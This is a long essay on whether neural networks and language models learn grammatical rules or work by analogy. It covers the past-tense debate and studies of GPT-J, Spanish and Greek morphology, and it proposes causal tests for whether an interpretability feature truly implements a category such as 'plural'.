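In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that learned past tenses without any explicit rule. One bank of on-off units represented the stem, and another represented the past tense. Each unit stood for features of three neighbouring sounds. For example, "help" ends in l, p and a word boundary, which switches on a unit for "liquid, then voiceless sound, then end of word". Every output unit j adds up what it receives from the input units:

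net_j = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ

Here aᵢ is 1 if input unit i is on and 0 if it is off, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from input unit i to output unit j. The further net_j rises above output unit j's threshold, the more likely that unit is to switch on. During training, the program compares the output with the correct past tense. If an output unit is off when it should be on, the program slightly strengthens its connections from all active input units and lowers its threshold. If the unit is on when it should be off, the program does the opposite.

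One of the network's output units stands for a final t after a voiceless consonant. "Help", "stop" and "lick" all end in voiceless consonants and add a t sound in the past tense, so training on each of them strengthens the connections to this unit. After enough such verbs, the network will also add a t to "rick", though it has no unit for "verb" or for "-ed". The same connections give "keep" its t, and other connections, strengthened by "sleep" and "creep", change its vowel.

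Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long rebuttal in 1988, and Kirov and Cotterell (2018) review its main objections in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*. Pinker and Prince estimated that the network's top output was the correct past tense for only about 67% of verbs. The network also made errors that people rarely make, such as "ated" for "ate" and "pang" for "pinged". Some of the trouble came from the three-sound code. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "algal" (straight) and "algalgal" (ramrod straight), which contain the same set of triples, so the network could not have told them apart. The code also gives "slit" and "silt" no triple in common, even though they share all their sounds.

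Other objections concerned the network's input and training. The network received only sounds, so it could not give "write" and "right" different past tenses. Like children, it first got "came" right, then switched to "comed", then recovered. But Rumelhart and McClelland had produced this pattern by training it mostly on irregular verbs and then suddenly adding many regular ones, and the mix of verbs that children hear doesn't change in that way. Pinker and Prince thought the failures came from the whole approach and would recur in any neural network.

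### Words and rules

Pinker and the neuroscientist Michael Ullman instead defend the looser version of words-and-rules theory, in which people can store regular forms too. A general operation adds -ed to anything stored in memory as a verb. When speakers need a past tense, they search memory and start this operation at the same time. If they find "held" in memory, it blocks "holded", and if they find nothing, they use the regular form by default. The memory is itself associative, much like Rumelhart and McClelland's network, which is how the theory explains why people sometimes produce "splung" as the past tense of the made-up verb "spling".

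McClelland and the neuropsychologist Karalyn Patterson drew three predictions from this theory: children should acquire the rule suddenly, it should apply uniformly to all verbs, and brain damage should be able to remove it separately. They argue that all three fail. Pinker's group had reported that a child, Adam, went from marking no regular past tenses to marking all of them within three months. But the 100% rate was based on only eight observations, and over six months around the same time his rate rose only from 24% to 44%.

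English has over 300 verbs that end in a voiceless fricative, like "rush" and "laugh", and all are regular. When Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes asked people to rate past tenses of invented verbs, regular forms got higher ratings if the verb fell into such a reliable group. A rule that applies to all verbs alike would not predict this difference. Meaning can also affect which past tense people choose. In an experiment by Michael Ramscar, people usually gave "frank" as the past tense of "frink" when the context suggested drinking, and gave "frinked" more often when it suggested blinking.

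German seemed to provide better evidence for a rule. Only a small fraction of German nouns take the plural -s, yet speakers use it for many names and foreign words, as if it were the default when they can't draw a plural from memory. If it is the default, that can't be simply because most nouns take it. McClelland and Patterson reply that speakers don't use -s uniformly. For example, two members of the Mann family are "Manns", but two girls called Ulrike can be "Ulriken".

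Their most interesting argument is that almost all irregular verbs partly follow the regular pattern. Of 181 English irregulars, 59% have a past tense that ends in t or d, as regular past tenses do. "Kept" is "keep" with a regular t and a different vowel. Nearly all the others, such as "sang", keep the consonants of the stem, which brings the number that share something with the regular pattern to 177. A single network explains this without extra assumptions because all verbs use the same connections. If memory supplies "kept" whole, the t is just part of the word. A defender of words and rules could answer that the t is left over from the history of English and that speakers memorise it, and the counts alone can't rule that out.

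McClelland and Patterson also concede that a theory with many rules of different strengths, which children learn gradually and which take sound and meaning into account, could become impossible to distinguish from a network by its behaviour. Albright and Hayes explained their ratings with such a theory. So the evidence counts against a single all-purpose rule for regular verbs, but much less against rules in general.

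### Patients who lose one kind of verb

Brain injuries seemed to offer a more direct test. Ullman and his coworkers described a patient with damage towards the front of the left hemisphere, who spoke haltingly and left out many endings. The patient produced 69% of irregular past tenses correctly but only 20% of regular ones and 5% of those for invented verbs. A second patient, with damage further back and trouble finding words, showed the opposite pattern, with 63% of irregular and 90% of regular forms correct, and made errors like "digged". Researchers call such a pair of cases a double dissociation. Damage to a rule in the first patient and to a store of words in the second would produce exactly this pattern.

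McClelland and Patterson attribute the first patient's results to pronunciation. The regular past tenses in that test ended in 2.0 consonants on average and the irregular ones in 1.2, so a patient with a speech problem would find the regular ones harder. With Helen Bird and others, they identified ten patients who did better on irregular verbs, then retested them on regular and irregular verbs that were equally complex in sound.

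| Task | Original list: irregular, regular | Matched list: irregular, regular |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the past tense | 37%, 20% | 26%, 29% |
| Repeating a word | 68%, 47% | 65%, 64% |
| Reading a word aloud | 44%, 24% | 41%, 27% |

The advantage for irregular verbs disappeared in the first two tasks but mostly remained in reading. The researchers attributed the remaining advantage to irregular forms like "ground" and "rose" also being names of concrete things. That is plausible, though it means the verbs on the matched list were not fully matched.

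The second patient's pattern needs a different explanation. In a network built by Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg, one part represents sound and another represents meaning. The meaning part helps the network identify "keep" as a particular verb and override its general tendency to add -ed, so damage to that part mainly harms irregular forms. Pinker and Ullman object that the meaning part had one unit per verb and no information about what the verbs meant, so it was in effect a lexicon. McClelland and Patterson accept that the network needs a better representation of meaning.

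Both accounts therefore have two parts that can be damaged separately, but they disagree about what the parts do. A patient who loses regular forms could have lost either a rule or the ability to pronounce forms like "helped". The same doubt would apply if switching off part of a language model impaired only its regular past tenses.

### Later neural networks

Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell tried the past tense again with a more capable design, an encoder-decoder, in which one network reads a stem sound by sound and another writes out the past tense. It got the past tense right for 98.9% of the regular verbs that were not in its training data. It produced no blends like "ated", and its only errors on unseen irregular verbs were forms like "throwed". So Pinker and Prince were wrong to expect the same failures from every network. Kirov and Cotterell also reported that the network's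 rankings of possible past tenses for invented verbs matched people's slightly better than the rankings from Albright and Hayes's rule model did.

That second result didn't hold up well. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained the same network 20 times from different random starting points. All the copies learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but they differed a good deal on invented verbs, and their correlation with people's answers for the regular forms ranged from 0.15 to 0.56. Pooling 50 copies, as if each were one participant, still didn't produce a good match, and the older rule model fitted people's answers best on six of eight measures.

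Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, gave similarly mixed results. Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, trained small transformers on the past tense and varied how many regular verbs they saw. With about 3,800 regular verbs in the training data, a transformer got 97% of new regular verbs right. With 129 regular and 129 irregular verbs in each pass through the data, it got 73%, and with 48 regular verbs it got 59%. Ma and Gao take this effect of the number of different verbs as evidence that the transformers had partly learned an abstract category of regular verbs. But Bybee's theory, which has no rules, also ties regularity to the number of different words that follow a pattern, so the result fits both explanations.

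They also had some transformers label each verb as regular or irregular before inflecting it. With equal numbers of regular and irregular verbs in training, one transformer correctly labeled 77% of new regular verbs and 79% of new irregular verbs, well above chance. With 48 regular verbs in training, the figures were 61% and 90%. The apparent category therefore depended heavily on the mix of training examples.

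### "-ity" and "-ness" in GPT-J

All these networks learned only to inflect verbs. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues tested GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021 trained on ordinary text. They chose it because its training text is public, so they could fit a rule model and an analogy model to words from that text and check which better predicted GPT-J's choices on invented words.

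The test was how to turn an adjective into a noun, as in "availability" or "selfishness". This is word formation rather than inflection, but it has an advantage over the past tense because the adjective's ending determines how regular the choice of suffix is. Adjectives in -able mostly take -ity and those in -ish always take -ness, while those in -ive and -ous can take either.

The rule model was Albright and Hayes's. It compares pairs of words, works out rules such as "add -ity after -tive", and applies the most reliable one that fits. The analogy model has no rules. It stores every adjective together with its noun and adds up how similar the new adjective x is to the stored ones:

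S(-ity) = Σⱼ nⱼ · s(x, j)

The sum runs over all stored adjectives j that have a noun in -ity, and s(x, j) is the similarity between x and j. A second sum covers the nouns in -ness, and the larger sum determines the suffix. In the type version, each noun counts once (nⱼ = 1), while in the token version it counts as many times as it occurs in the training text.

The two versions predict different nouns for the invented adjective "pepulative". Most adjectives in -lative take -ity more often than -ness, but "manipulative" is especially similar to "pepulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text against 26 for "manipulativity". Suppose, using made-up similarities, that "manipulative" scores 0.5 and ten less similar adjectives score 0.1 each, and that each of the ten has an -ity noun that occurs 50 times. The type version gives -ity 10·0.1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and -ness 0.5.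 The token version gives -ity 10·0.1·50 + 0.5·26 = 63 and -ness 0.5·1,544 = 772. GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness", as the token version predicts. The rule model predicted -ity whether it counted types or tokens.

Hofmann and colleagues made up 50 adjectives for each of four endings. Using 12 prompts, they compared the probabilities GPT-J gave to the two possible nouns for each adjective. The last four columns show how often each model predicted GPT-J's choice.

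| Ending | Nouns in -ity, -ness in the training text | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081, 1,034 | .893 | .893 | .893 | .893 |
| -ish | 0, 1,502 | .997 | .997 | .997 | .997 |
| -ive | 4,508, 2,438 | .658 | .662 | .622 | .688 |
| -ous | 1,372, 2,450 | .657 | .613 | .610 | .703 |

The first two rows show why testing regular words can't distinguish the mechanisms. All four models choose -ity for every adjective in -able and -ness for every adjective in -ish, so their scores are the rates at which GPT-J did the same. GPT-J departed from -ness only twice in 600 choices, with "turgeishity" and "prienishity". Any model that learns the usual ending would get these scores. Subject-verb agreement, where most earlier studies looked for rules in language models, has the same problem because it is just as regular.

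For the other two endings, -ive and -ous, the rule and analogy models agreed on only 54% of the adjectives, and the token version of the analogy model fitted GPT-J best. Its lead was modest, at 2.6 points over the token version of the rule model for -ive, which is not statistically significant, and 4.6 points over the next best model for -ous. It still failed to predict about 30% of GPT-J's choices. When every noun counted only once, analogy did worse than rules, so counting occurrences seems to matter as much as working by analogy.

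This still leaves a mixed account open, in which GPT-J uses analogy for -ive and -ous and rules for the regular endings. Words-and-rules theory would lead one to expect exactly that. Hofmann and colleagues therefore turned to real words and frequency. If a rule builds "selfishness" afresh each time, it shouldn't matter how often GPT-J has seen the word. They took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the training text and measured GPT-J's confidence in it:

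confidence = log P(noun that occurs) − log P(noun that does not)

They then compared nouns that occur up to 10 times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. Confidence was higher for the frequent nouns with every prompt and all ten endings they examined, including -ish, -less, -ed and -ing, which almost always take -ness. The effect was larger where the choice between -ity and -ness was more mixed, as measured by entropy, which is 1 for an even split. On the counts in the table, entropy is 0 for -ish, 0.42 for -able and 0.93 for -ive. Across endings and prompts, it accounted for 75% of the variation in the size of the frequency effect.

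Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule, but the data don't quite support that. They do show that GPT-J stores a great deal about individual nouns. Another result also shows this. Across 48,995 real adjectives, GPT-J gave the higher probability to the noun that was more common in its training text 89.5% of the time. But a model could have a rule and store frequent nouns too. Training raises the probability of any string that appears often, so "selfishness" would gain on "selfishity" even if a rule had supplied the -ness. The test therefore excludes only a rule without stored nouns. The link with entropy is harder to explain by a rule combined with stored nouns, although a rule that weakens as its exceptions accumulate might produce it.

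People seem to generalise differently from GPT-J. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native speakers to choose nouns for the same invented adjectives, and the type version of analogy best predicted their majority choices, matching 76% for -ive and 64% for -ous. GPT-J agreed with people on 63% for -ive and 50% for -ous, and GPT-4, a newer and much stronger model, on only 44% and 40%. With 50 adjectives per ending and two options, the GPT-4 figures are not clearly different from guessing. People apparently count how many different words follow a pattern, whereas these two models were swayed by how often particular words occur. Both models are old, and a current one might choose differently.

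### Tests of productivity in Spanish and Greek

Two studies from 2026 look at languages with much richer inflection than English. Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, studied Spanish verbs like "poner" (to put). Spanish has separate indicative forms, mainly for statements, and subjunctive forms, for things like wishes and doubts:

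| | Indicative | Subjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| I | **pong**o | **pong**a |
| you | pones | **pong**as |
| he or she | pone | **pong**a |
| we | ponemos | **pong**amos |
| you (plural) | ponéis | **pong**áis |
| they | ponen | **pong**an |

The seven forms with "pong-" make a rough L shape. No shared sound or meaning explains why "I put" goes with the subjunctive. Linguists disagree about whether speakers have this grouping as a category, but if they do, it is a purely grammatical one.

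Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues trained small transformers of five designs to produce a verb form from two other forms of the same verb. In the most realistic condition, about 10% of the training verbs had the L-shaped pattern. Three of the designs ignored the order of grammatical tags such as "singular" and "subjunctive" in the input. These three got 68 to 75% of the stems right for L-shaped verbs they hadn't seen, while the other two got 40% and 57%.

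To test whether the transformers had learned the L shape itself, the researchers scored each of the table's twelve cells and used an algorithm to sort the scores into two groups. The groups matched the L for all three order-free designs, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the scoring itself can create the L. The score was the transformer's accuracy in the seven L cells but one minus its accuracy in the other five. A transformer that got 80% of stems right in every cell would therefore score 0.8 in the L cells and 0.2 elsewhere, and the algorithm would sort those scores into a perfect L.

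The invented verbs are more informative. In an earlier experiment, 107 Spanish speakers had seen two forms of verbs with made-up stem changes, such as "bus-" and "but-", and had supplied a third. The transformers did the same task. These are the shares of expected stems, with the transformers trained in the 10% condition:

| | "I" form, indicative | Subjunctive forms |
|---|---|---|
| People | 37% | 27–29% |
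| Three order-free designs | 0–4% | 79–88% |
| Other two designs | 47–50% | 47–50% |

Every design scored higher than people on average, but none showed the human preference for the "I" form. The order-free transformers had something closer to a subjunctive stem than an L-shaped one, since they left out the cell that makes the pattern an L. The made-up changes don't occur in Spanish, so the unfamiliar sounds may have caused part of the failure, although people faced the same sounds and erred in a different direction.

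*MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) has 500 test items on the inflection of Greek nouns, adjectives and verbs. A model first has to pick the right form from four candidates and then, in a separate task, write it without seeing any candidates. Most models scored much lower on writing. Qwen3.6-27B, an open general-purpose model, scored 82% on picking and 63% on writing. Meltemi, a smaller model built for Greek, dropped from 77% to 14%. The best scores, 91% and 84%, came from a model that the test's developers had further trained on Greek inflection, without using the words in the test.

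Perros and colleagues avoided common words so that a correct form would reflect "the rule rather than a memorized form". Rarity makes recall less likely but doesn't rule it out. About half the words occur one to ten times per million, and even a word at the bottom of that range would appear about 10,000 times in ten billion words of Greek text. Even if recall were impossible, a model could still inflect a rare noun the way it inflects similar nouns. The test is a useful measure of how well models produce Greek forms, but a high score can't show whether a model used a rule or analogy.

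Low scores are also hard to interpret. Perros and colleagues suggest that the Greek-built models rely on memorised forms, because these models recognise many forms they can't write. But writing a form also requires following instructions about format, and Meltemi scored only 35% on a separate English test of following instructions.

### Rule-like behaviour and grammatical features

A language model that continues "the wugs" with "are" produces what a plural rule would produce. The model may have a feature for "plural" that it applies to any noun, or it may have learned that tokens similar to "wugs" usually come before "are". Testing more regular nouns would make the result more reliable but wouldn't favor either explanation.

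The analogy model shows how a convincing feature could arise without a rule. Subtracting its sum for -ness from its sum for -ity gives a number that is positive for every adjective to which the model gives -ity. This number measures only the adjective's resemblance to particular words. Even so, a researcher who found a direction in GPT-J's activations that carried such a number could reasonably label it "takes -ity", and the label would predict GPT-J's choices well. If "manipulativeness" had been rarer in the training text, the number for "pepulative" would have been different, even though the category had not changed.

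A researcher could also make the opposite mistake, because a network without explicit rules can still develop something much like the categories that a rule would need. Corkery and colleagues looked inside one of their past-tense networks and found that its representations of sounds fell into three groups. With one exception, the groups matched the sounds that come before each pronunciation of -ed, as in "liked", "loved" and "hated". Nobody had given the network these groups or a rule that refers to them. McClelland and Patterson likewise expect a network to come very close to a categorical rule wherever the pattern in the data is fully regular. For such patterns, a researcher would have to examine how the network produces its answers, because the answers would be the same with or without a rule.

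## What a feature must do to implement a category

A label like "plural noun" can stand for any of four claims about a feature, whether the feature is an SAE latent or a direction learned by a probe.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The feature resembles the category | Its strongest examples belong to the category |
| It tracks the category | It follows membership even where membership and its usual signs, such as a final -s, come apart |
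| The model uses it | Changing it, within the range of values it normally takes, changes behaviour that the category governs, such as the choice between "is" and "are" |
| It implements the category | It carries membership for old and new words alike, feeds all the behaviours the category governs, and leaves other behaviours alone |

None of the first three claims is enough for the fourth. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a latent in Llama-3.1-8B with an automatic label about third-person singular verbs. With their own method, they described it as responding to "titles of films that include the word 'Hates'". "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the latent resembles that category, but we shouldn't expect it to be active on "walks".

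A feature can also track a category even if the model never uses the feature to identify that category. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70M have any effect on the verb. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) illustrates the general point with tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even though nothing in the tree uses that information.

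A feature also does not implement a category merely because the model uses it. According to Solinsky and Pakhomov, Pythia-70M uses latent 429, one of its later latents, to produce plural verbs only when other words separate the subject from the verb. The latent therefore matters in "the dogs in the park are" but not in "the dogs are". A model can also use a feature that tracks the category badly. For example, a latent that tracked final -s would help a model choose verbs, because most words that end in -s before a verb are plural nouns.

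### What "represents" can mean

Interpretability papers often say that a model "represents" grammatical number, which could mean any of the four claims or something weaker. In the loosest sense that *Use and usability* (2026) describes, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, whether or not the state affects behaviour. For example, a person's heart rate represents their excitement in this sense.

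*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three stricter criteria. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding tests the first criterion with a probe that has to succeed on inputs it was not trained on. Passing this test does not establish tracking, because if every plural in the test inputs ends in -s, a probe that has learned only the -s will pass.

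Harding's criteria are relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. The objection seems right for grammatical labels. "Plural" is useful to a grammarian because one property accounts for the forms of verbs, pronouns and other words. A feature that mattered for only one of these would need a narrower name. The fourth claim therefore requires a feature to contribute to all the behaviours.

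### From top examples to a label

The usual route to a label is an argument with two hidden premises:

1. The words on which the latent is most active are all plural nouns.
2. If the words on which a latent is most active share a property, the latent is active on words with that property and inactive on others. **(This premise fails.)**
3. So the latent is active on plural nouns and inactive on other words.
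4. A latent that is active on exactly the members of a category is how the model represents the category.
5. So the latent is how the model represents plural nouns.

Premise 2 can't be true in general, because it contradicts itself when the top words share two properties. For example, if the top words are all plural nouns and all refer to people, as "voters" and "farmers" do, the premise implies that the latent should be active on "teacher" because it refers to a person, but inactive on it because it is singular.

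Even if a researcher picks the right property, the latent may not be active on all the words that have it. He et al. asked a language model to write texts that fitted a latent's label, then checked whether the latent was active on them. Across six layers of three models, default labels from Neuronpedia, a platform that publishes automatic explanations, scored 16 to 38% on this test. Labels from their explainer, which they had trained to prefer explanations that passed the test, scored 27 to 58%.

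A low score could come from a flaw in the label or in the latent. Tian and colleagues worked from example passages for this reason, and when they tried adding automatic descriptions, the new texts activated the latents less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general. They also describe a known problem with latents called feature absorption, in which a latent for "math" stays inactive on passages about algebra because a more specific "algebra" latent is active instead. SAE training encourages absorption because it rewards using few latents. A plural latent could similarly stay inactive on "children" because a latent for that one word is active instead.

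Premise 4 has a different kind of problem because it equates tracking a category with implementing it. Only an experiment that changes the latent can show whether it does both in a given model.

### Crossing the plural with final -s

A researcher can repair the argument by testing the latent on words for which the rival labels disagree. Suppose a latent's top examples fit both "plural noun" and "word ending in -s". The researcher picks words for all four combinations of plural meaning and final -s, leaving out awkward ones like "scissors" for now, and records how often the latent is active. These firing rates are invented:

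| | Ends in -s | Does not end in -s |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | 90% ("lamps") | 20% ("women") |
| Not plural | 70% ("news") | 2% ("lamp") |

Two measures show how well a label fits. Precision is the share of the words activating the latent that fit the label, and recall is the share of the words fitting the label that activate the latent:

precision = (active words that fit the label) / (all active words)

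recall = (active words that fit the label) / (all words that fit the label)

A first, small sample of ordinary text might contain 50 plurals like "lamps", 100 singulars like "lamp" and, by chance, no words of the other two kinds. At the rates above, the latent is active on 45 of the plurals and 2 of the singulars. Both labels apply to the same 50 words, so both have a precision of 45/47, or 96%, and a recall of 45/50, or 90%. These scores are good enough that a researcher could easily stop testing there.

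Suppose a sample has 50 words of each of the four kinds. The latent is active on 45 of the plural nouns ending in -s, 10 of the other plural nouns, 35 of the other words ending in -s, and 1 of the remaining words, or 91 in all. "Plural noun" fits 45 + 10 = 55 of these, and "word ending in -s" fits 45 + 35 = 80.

| | Ordinary text: precision, recall | Crossed words: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
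| "Plural noun" | 96%, 90% | 60%, 55% |
| "Word ending in -s" | 96%, 90% | 88%, 80% |

The second label is clearly better, but the latent also has some connection with the plural beyond spelling. Averaged over the table, a final -s raises the firing rate by 69 percentage points, and being plural raises it by 19. Reporting the four rates themselves is best because, unlike precision, they don't change with the mix of words in the test.

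The same precaution applies to measures that use a latent's strength. Solinsky and Pakhomov screened features with Cliff's delta, which compares every plural with every singular:

δ = P(stronger on the plural) − P(stronger on the singular)

They kept features with a delta above 0.7 or below −0.7. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.7 means the feature is stronger on the plural in 85% of pairs. If the invented latent is equally strong on every word that activates it, delta is 0.9 × 0.98 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.88 for words like "lamps" against words like "lamp", which is above the cutoff. For words like "women" against words like "news", delta is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.50.

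### Hard cases for "plural"

In many English words, the plural and its usual signs do not occur together, and some of these words also have one function of the plural without another.

| Phrase | Ends in -s? | More than one thing? | "This" or "these"? | "Is" or "are"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the three sheep | no | yes | these | are |
| the children | no | yes | these | are |
| the scissors (one pair) | yes | no | these | are |
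| the news | yes | no | this | is |
| the committee (British English) | no | one group, several people | this | either |
| she runs | yes | no | neither | neither |
| the wugs | yes | yes | these | are |

The test for resemblance counts how many of the words that activate a feature most strongly, say the top 50, are plural nouns. This count may not cover "children", "news" or "scissors", because none of them has to be in the top 50. A feature that tracks the plural should be active on "children" and inactive on "news", as in the crossed table. It should also be active on "scissors" if it tracks grammatical number, but not if it tracks the number of objects.

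Ambiguous words such as "sheep" and "runs" have to be tested in sentences, with a feature from a later layer, where context can matter. A plural-noun feature should activate on "runs" in "two runs" but not in "she runs". The clue also has to come before the ambiguous word. A model that processes text from left to right hasn't reached "are" when it processes "sheep" in "the sheep are", so an ambiguous activation there would not be an error.

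A nonce plural like "wugs" is a weak test because it ends in -s, and the feature may be responding only to that ending. A better test uses an irregular nonce plural introduced in context, as in "Here is one wug and here are two weeg. The weeg ...", along with a nonce singular that ends in -s, such as "one tass". A feature that tracks the plural should be active on "weeg" and inactive on "tass". The tokenizer will probably split such words, so the researcher should measure the feature's activation at the last token of each word.

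"Committee" is the hardest case, and tracking alone can't settle it. Many British speakers accept "this committee are" but not "these committee". If one feature supplied the plural for both "these" and "are", speakers who accept "are" with "committee" should also accept "these". English may have two number categories that usually agree, or one category with an exception, and linguists differ on such questions. A researcher has to say which analysis and which variety of English a label refers to before "committee" can be evidence for or against that label.

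### Testing use

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers can replace the feature's value in one sentence with its value in another. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, run a model on "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and on "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Then they rerun the first sentence with one direction of the activation taken from the second. If b and s are the two activations and a is the feature's direction, with length 1, the new activation is

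b + (s·a − b·a)a

so everything at right angles to a stays the same. Because the new value comes from a real sentence, the test avoids forcing the feature to a strength it never reaches in normal operation. Arora and colleagues measure the result by the log odds-ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.1 before the swap, and 0.2 and 0.4 after it. The result is

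log((0.6 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.2)) = log 12 ≈ 2.5

and a feature with no effect would score 0.

The output also has to change in the right way. In an example that Harding credits to a referee, a model assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are" after "the man with the children". If removing number information changes the split to 50/50, the model was probably using that information. If the result is instead 99% "was" and 1% "were", the model has become worse at the task, but the change affected tense rather than number.

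A second check is to change a word that shouldn't matter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes 32,000 prompts built from 40 subject nouns and 20 distractors (other nouns in the sentence). Substituting values from a prompt whose subject differs in number should change the verb, but substituting values from a prompt whose distractor differs in number should not. The design also uses different words and templates to choose features and to test them.

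That separation matters because a strong enough search can find a direction that changes the output in almost any way. Arora and colleagues compared a linear probe with a method that searches for the direction with the greatest effect. Across 29 grammatical tasks in Pythia-70M, the search averaged a log odds-ratio of 7.60 and the probe 2.70. But the search could also make models produce arbitrary outputs unrelated to grammar. After they adjusted for this, the scores were 2.87 and 2.86.

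The hard cases are useful here too. "The one sheep" and "the three sheep" make a good pair for a swap because the noun is the same token in both. On "the news", raising the feature to a normal plural value should make the model prefer "are". The test is whether the verb follows the feature, so it doesn't matter that "the news are" is bad English. Lowering the feature on "the children" should make the model favour "is". A researcher can also lower it on "scissors" and "weeg" and check whether the model switches from "are" to "is". "She runs" can't be tested this way because "runs" is itself the verb.

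### Testing implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an exact account of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. The algorithm is a set of variables that affect one another, and a translation τ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if

τ(result of running the network with change i) = result of running the algorithm with change ω(i)

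for every change i in a suitable set, where ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm. In other words, a researcher gets the same answer by changing the network and translating the result as by making the matching change in the algorithm.

For the plural, the algorithm could be a small piece of grammar with one variable, number, which the subject sets and which later words depend on. If a feature implements that variable, moving it from its singular to its plural value on "the dog" should have these effects:

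| What the model predicts later | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present-tense verb | is, barks | are, bark |
| Reflexive pronoun | itself | themselves |
| Pronoun in the next sentence | it | they |
| Past-tense verb | barked | barked |
| Kind of animal | dog | dog |

If the verb changes but the model still writes "itself", the feature represents number for verbs at most. If "barked" becomes less likely than "meowed", the intervention has affected something other than number. The table leaves out "these" because it comes before the noun, so the noun's number can't affect a left-to-right model's prediction of it. The test for "these" is instead whether it leads the model to predict a plural noun through the same feature.

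The researcher then repeats the test on hard cases and new words. A feature that passes for "dog" and "child" but not for the invented noun "weeg" could be a summary of what the model has stored about known nouns. "Scissors" should lead to both "are" and "them", even when there is only one pair. "Committee" should fail in a particular way if British English has two number categories, one that determines the verb form and another that determines the choice between "this" and "these".

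Harding's third criterion adds a test based on the model's mistakes. In a hypothetical example, the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. If so, correcting only that information should improve the judgment. Similarly, when a model writes "the children is", a feature that implements the plural should often have the wrong value, and correcting it should produce "are". *Representation in large language models* doesn't accept the possibility of error as a requirement for representation. The test is still useful because it can connect a feature to mistakes the model makes without intervention.

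Passing weaker tests doesn't seem to reliably predict passing causal ones. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) listed conditions that a concept should meet and tested neural networks on each. The networks met several conditions but failed the causal ones.

### Groups of features

One objection is that these tests expect too much of a single feature. Geiger and colleagues build a small network that shows how a group can carry something that none of its members does. Two of its units compare inputs x₁ and x₂:

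h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The inputs are the same exactly when h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Either unit alone is ambiguous, because when h₁ is 0, x₁ could be equal to x₂ or smaller. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither implements "same", though together they do.

This objection is a good one and may apply to Pythia-70M, where several plural latents affect the verb and each covers a different range of nouns. Researchers can address it by applying the four claims to the group. They can combine the latents into one value, for example by adding their strengths, and change them together. A latent that doesn't activate on "children" because a more specific one does will then pass as long as the group includes both.

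This freedom creates a problem, because a large enough group can fit anything. A thousand latents that each respond to a different plural noun would have perfect precision and recall on those thousand words, but would amount to a stored list. Sutter and coworkers proved a much more general result in 2025. Under fairly mild conditions, every network implements every algorithm that fits its behaviour if researchers may use translations of any complexity. Geiger and colleagues accept this as a consequence of their definition, but argue that such an implementation explains little unless it also predicts what the network does with new inputs. So a researcher should fix the group and the way of combining its latents on one set of words, then test both on other words, including nonce words such as "weeg", on which the stored list would fail.

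### Graded categories

Another objection is that grammatical categories have no sharp boundaries in people's minds, so a feature shouldn't need them. "Committee" seems less plural than "children" but more plural than "table". Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that word vectors, an earlier way of representing words as lists of numbers, naturally capture vagueness through degrees of similarity.

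The tests can allow for this by replacing yes-or-no membership with a degree. If British writers use "are" with "committee" 30% of the time and with "government" 20% (again invented), a feature that tracks this should be somewhat stronger on "committee" than on "government", and much stronger on "children". But its strength has to vary with how often a noun takes a plural verb. Latent 108 in Pythia-70M is strong on "voters" and may be weak on "lamps", though "lamps" is no less plural. Such a difference would come from meaning, so treating the plural as graded wouldn't justify it. Nor would it justify a feature that grows weaker as nouns look less like familiar plurals, since "weeg" takes "are" as firmly as "wugs" does.

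### Whether people would pass

People also make agreement errors, such as "the key to the cabinets are", and they don't always extend patterns to invented words. In the Spanish experiment with made-up verbs, participants gave the expected stem less than half the time. If people would fail the strictest standard, it may seem unfair to hold models to it.

Some of these failures are compatible with implementation. Linguists have long distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, which also depends on memory and attention. A speaker who says "the key to the cabinets are" may have an intact number category but have taken its value from the wrong noun. The test on mistakes allows for this. Geiger and colleagues also allow for approximate implementation, where a simpler algorithm may be the better explanation even if it fits slightly less well.

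If people failed in ways that couldn't be explained like this, we should conclude that people don't implement the category either. That wouldn't make the claim true of a model. In practice nobody can run the whole test on people, because it requires changing one piece of information in the brain and leaving the rest alone, which is also why the dispute over "walked" has lasted so long. Researchers can run this experiment on models, so it would be odd to settle for the indirect evidence that psycholinguists have had to rely on.

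### Labels that are good enough for a purpose

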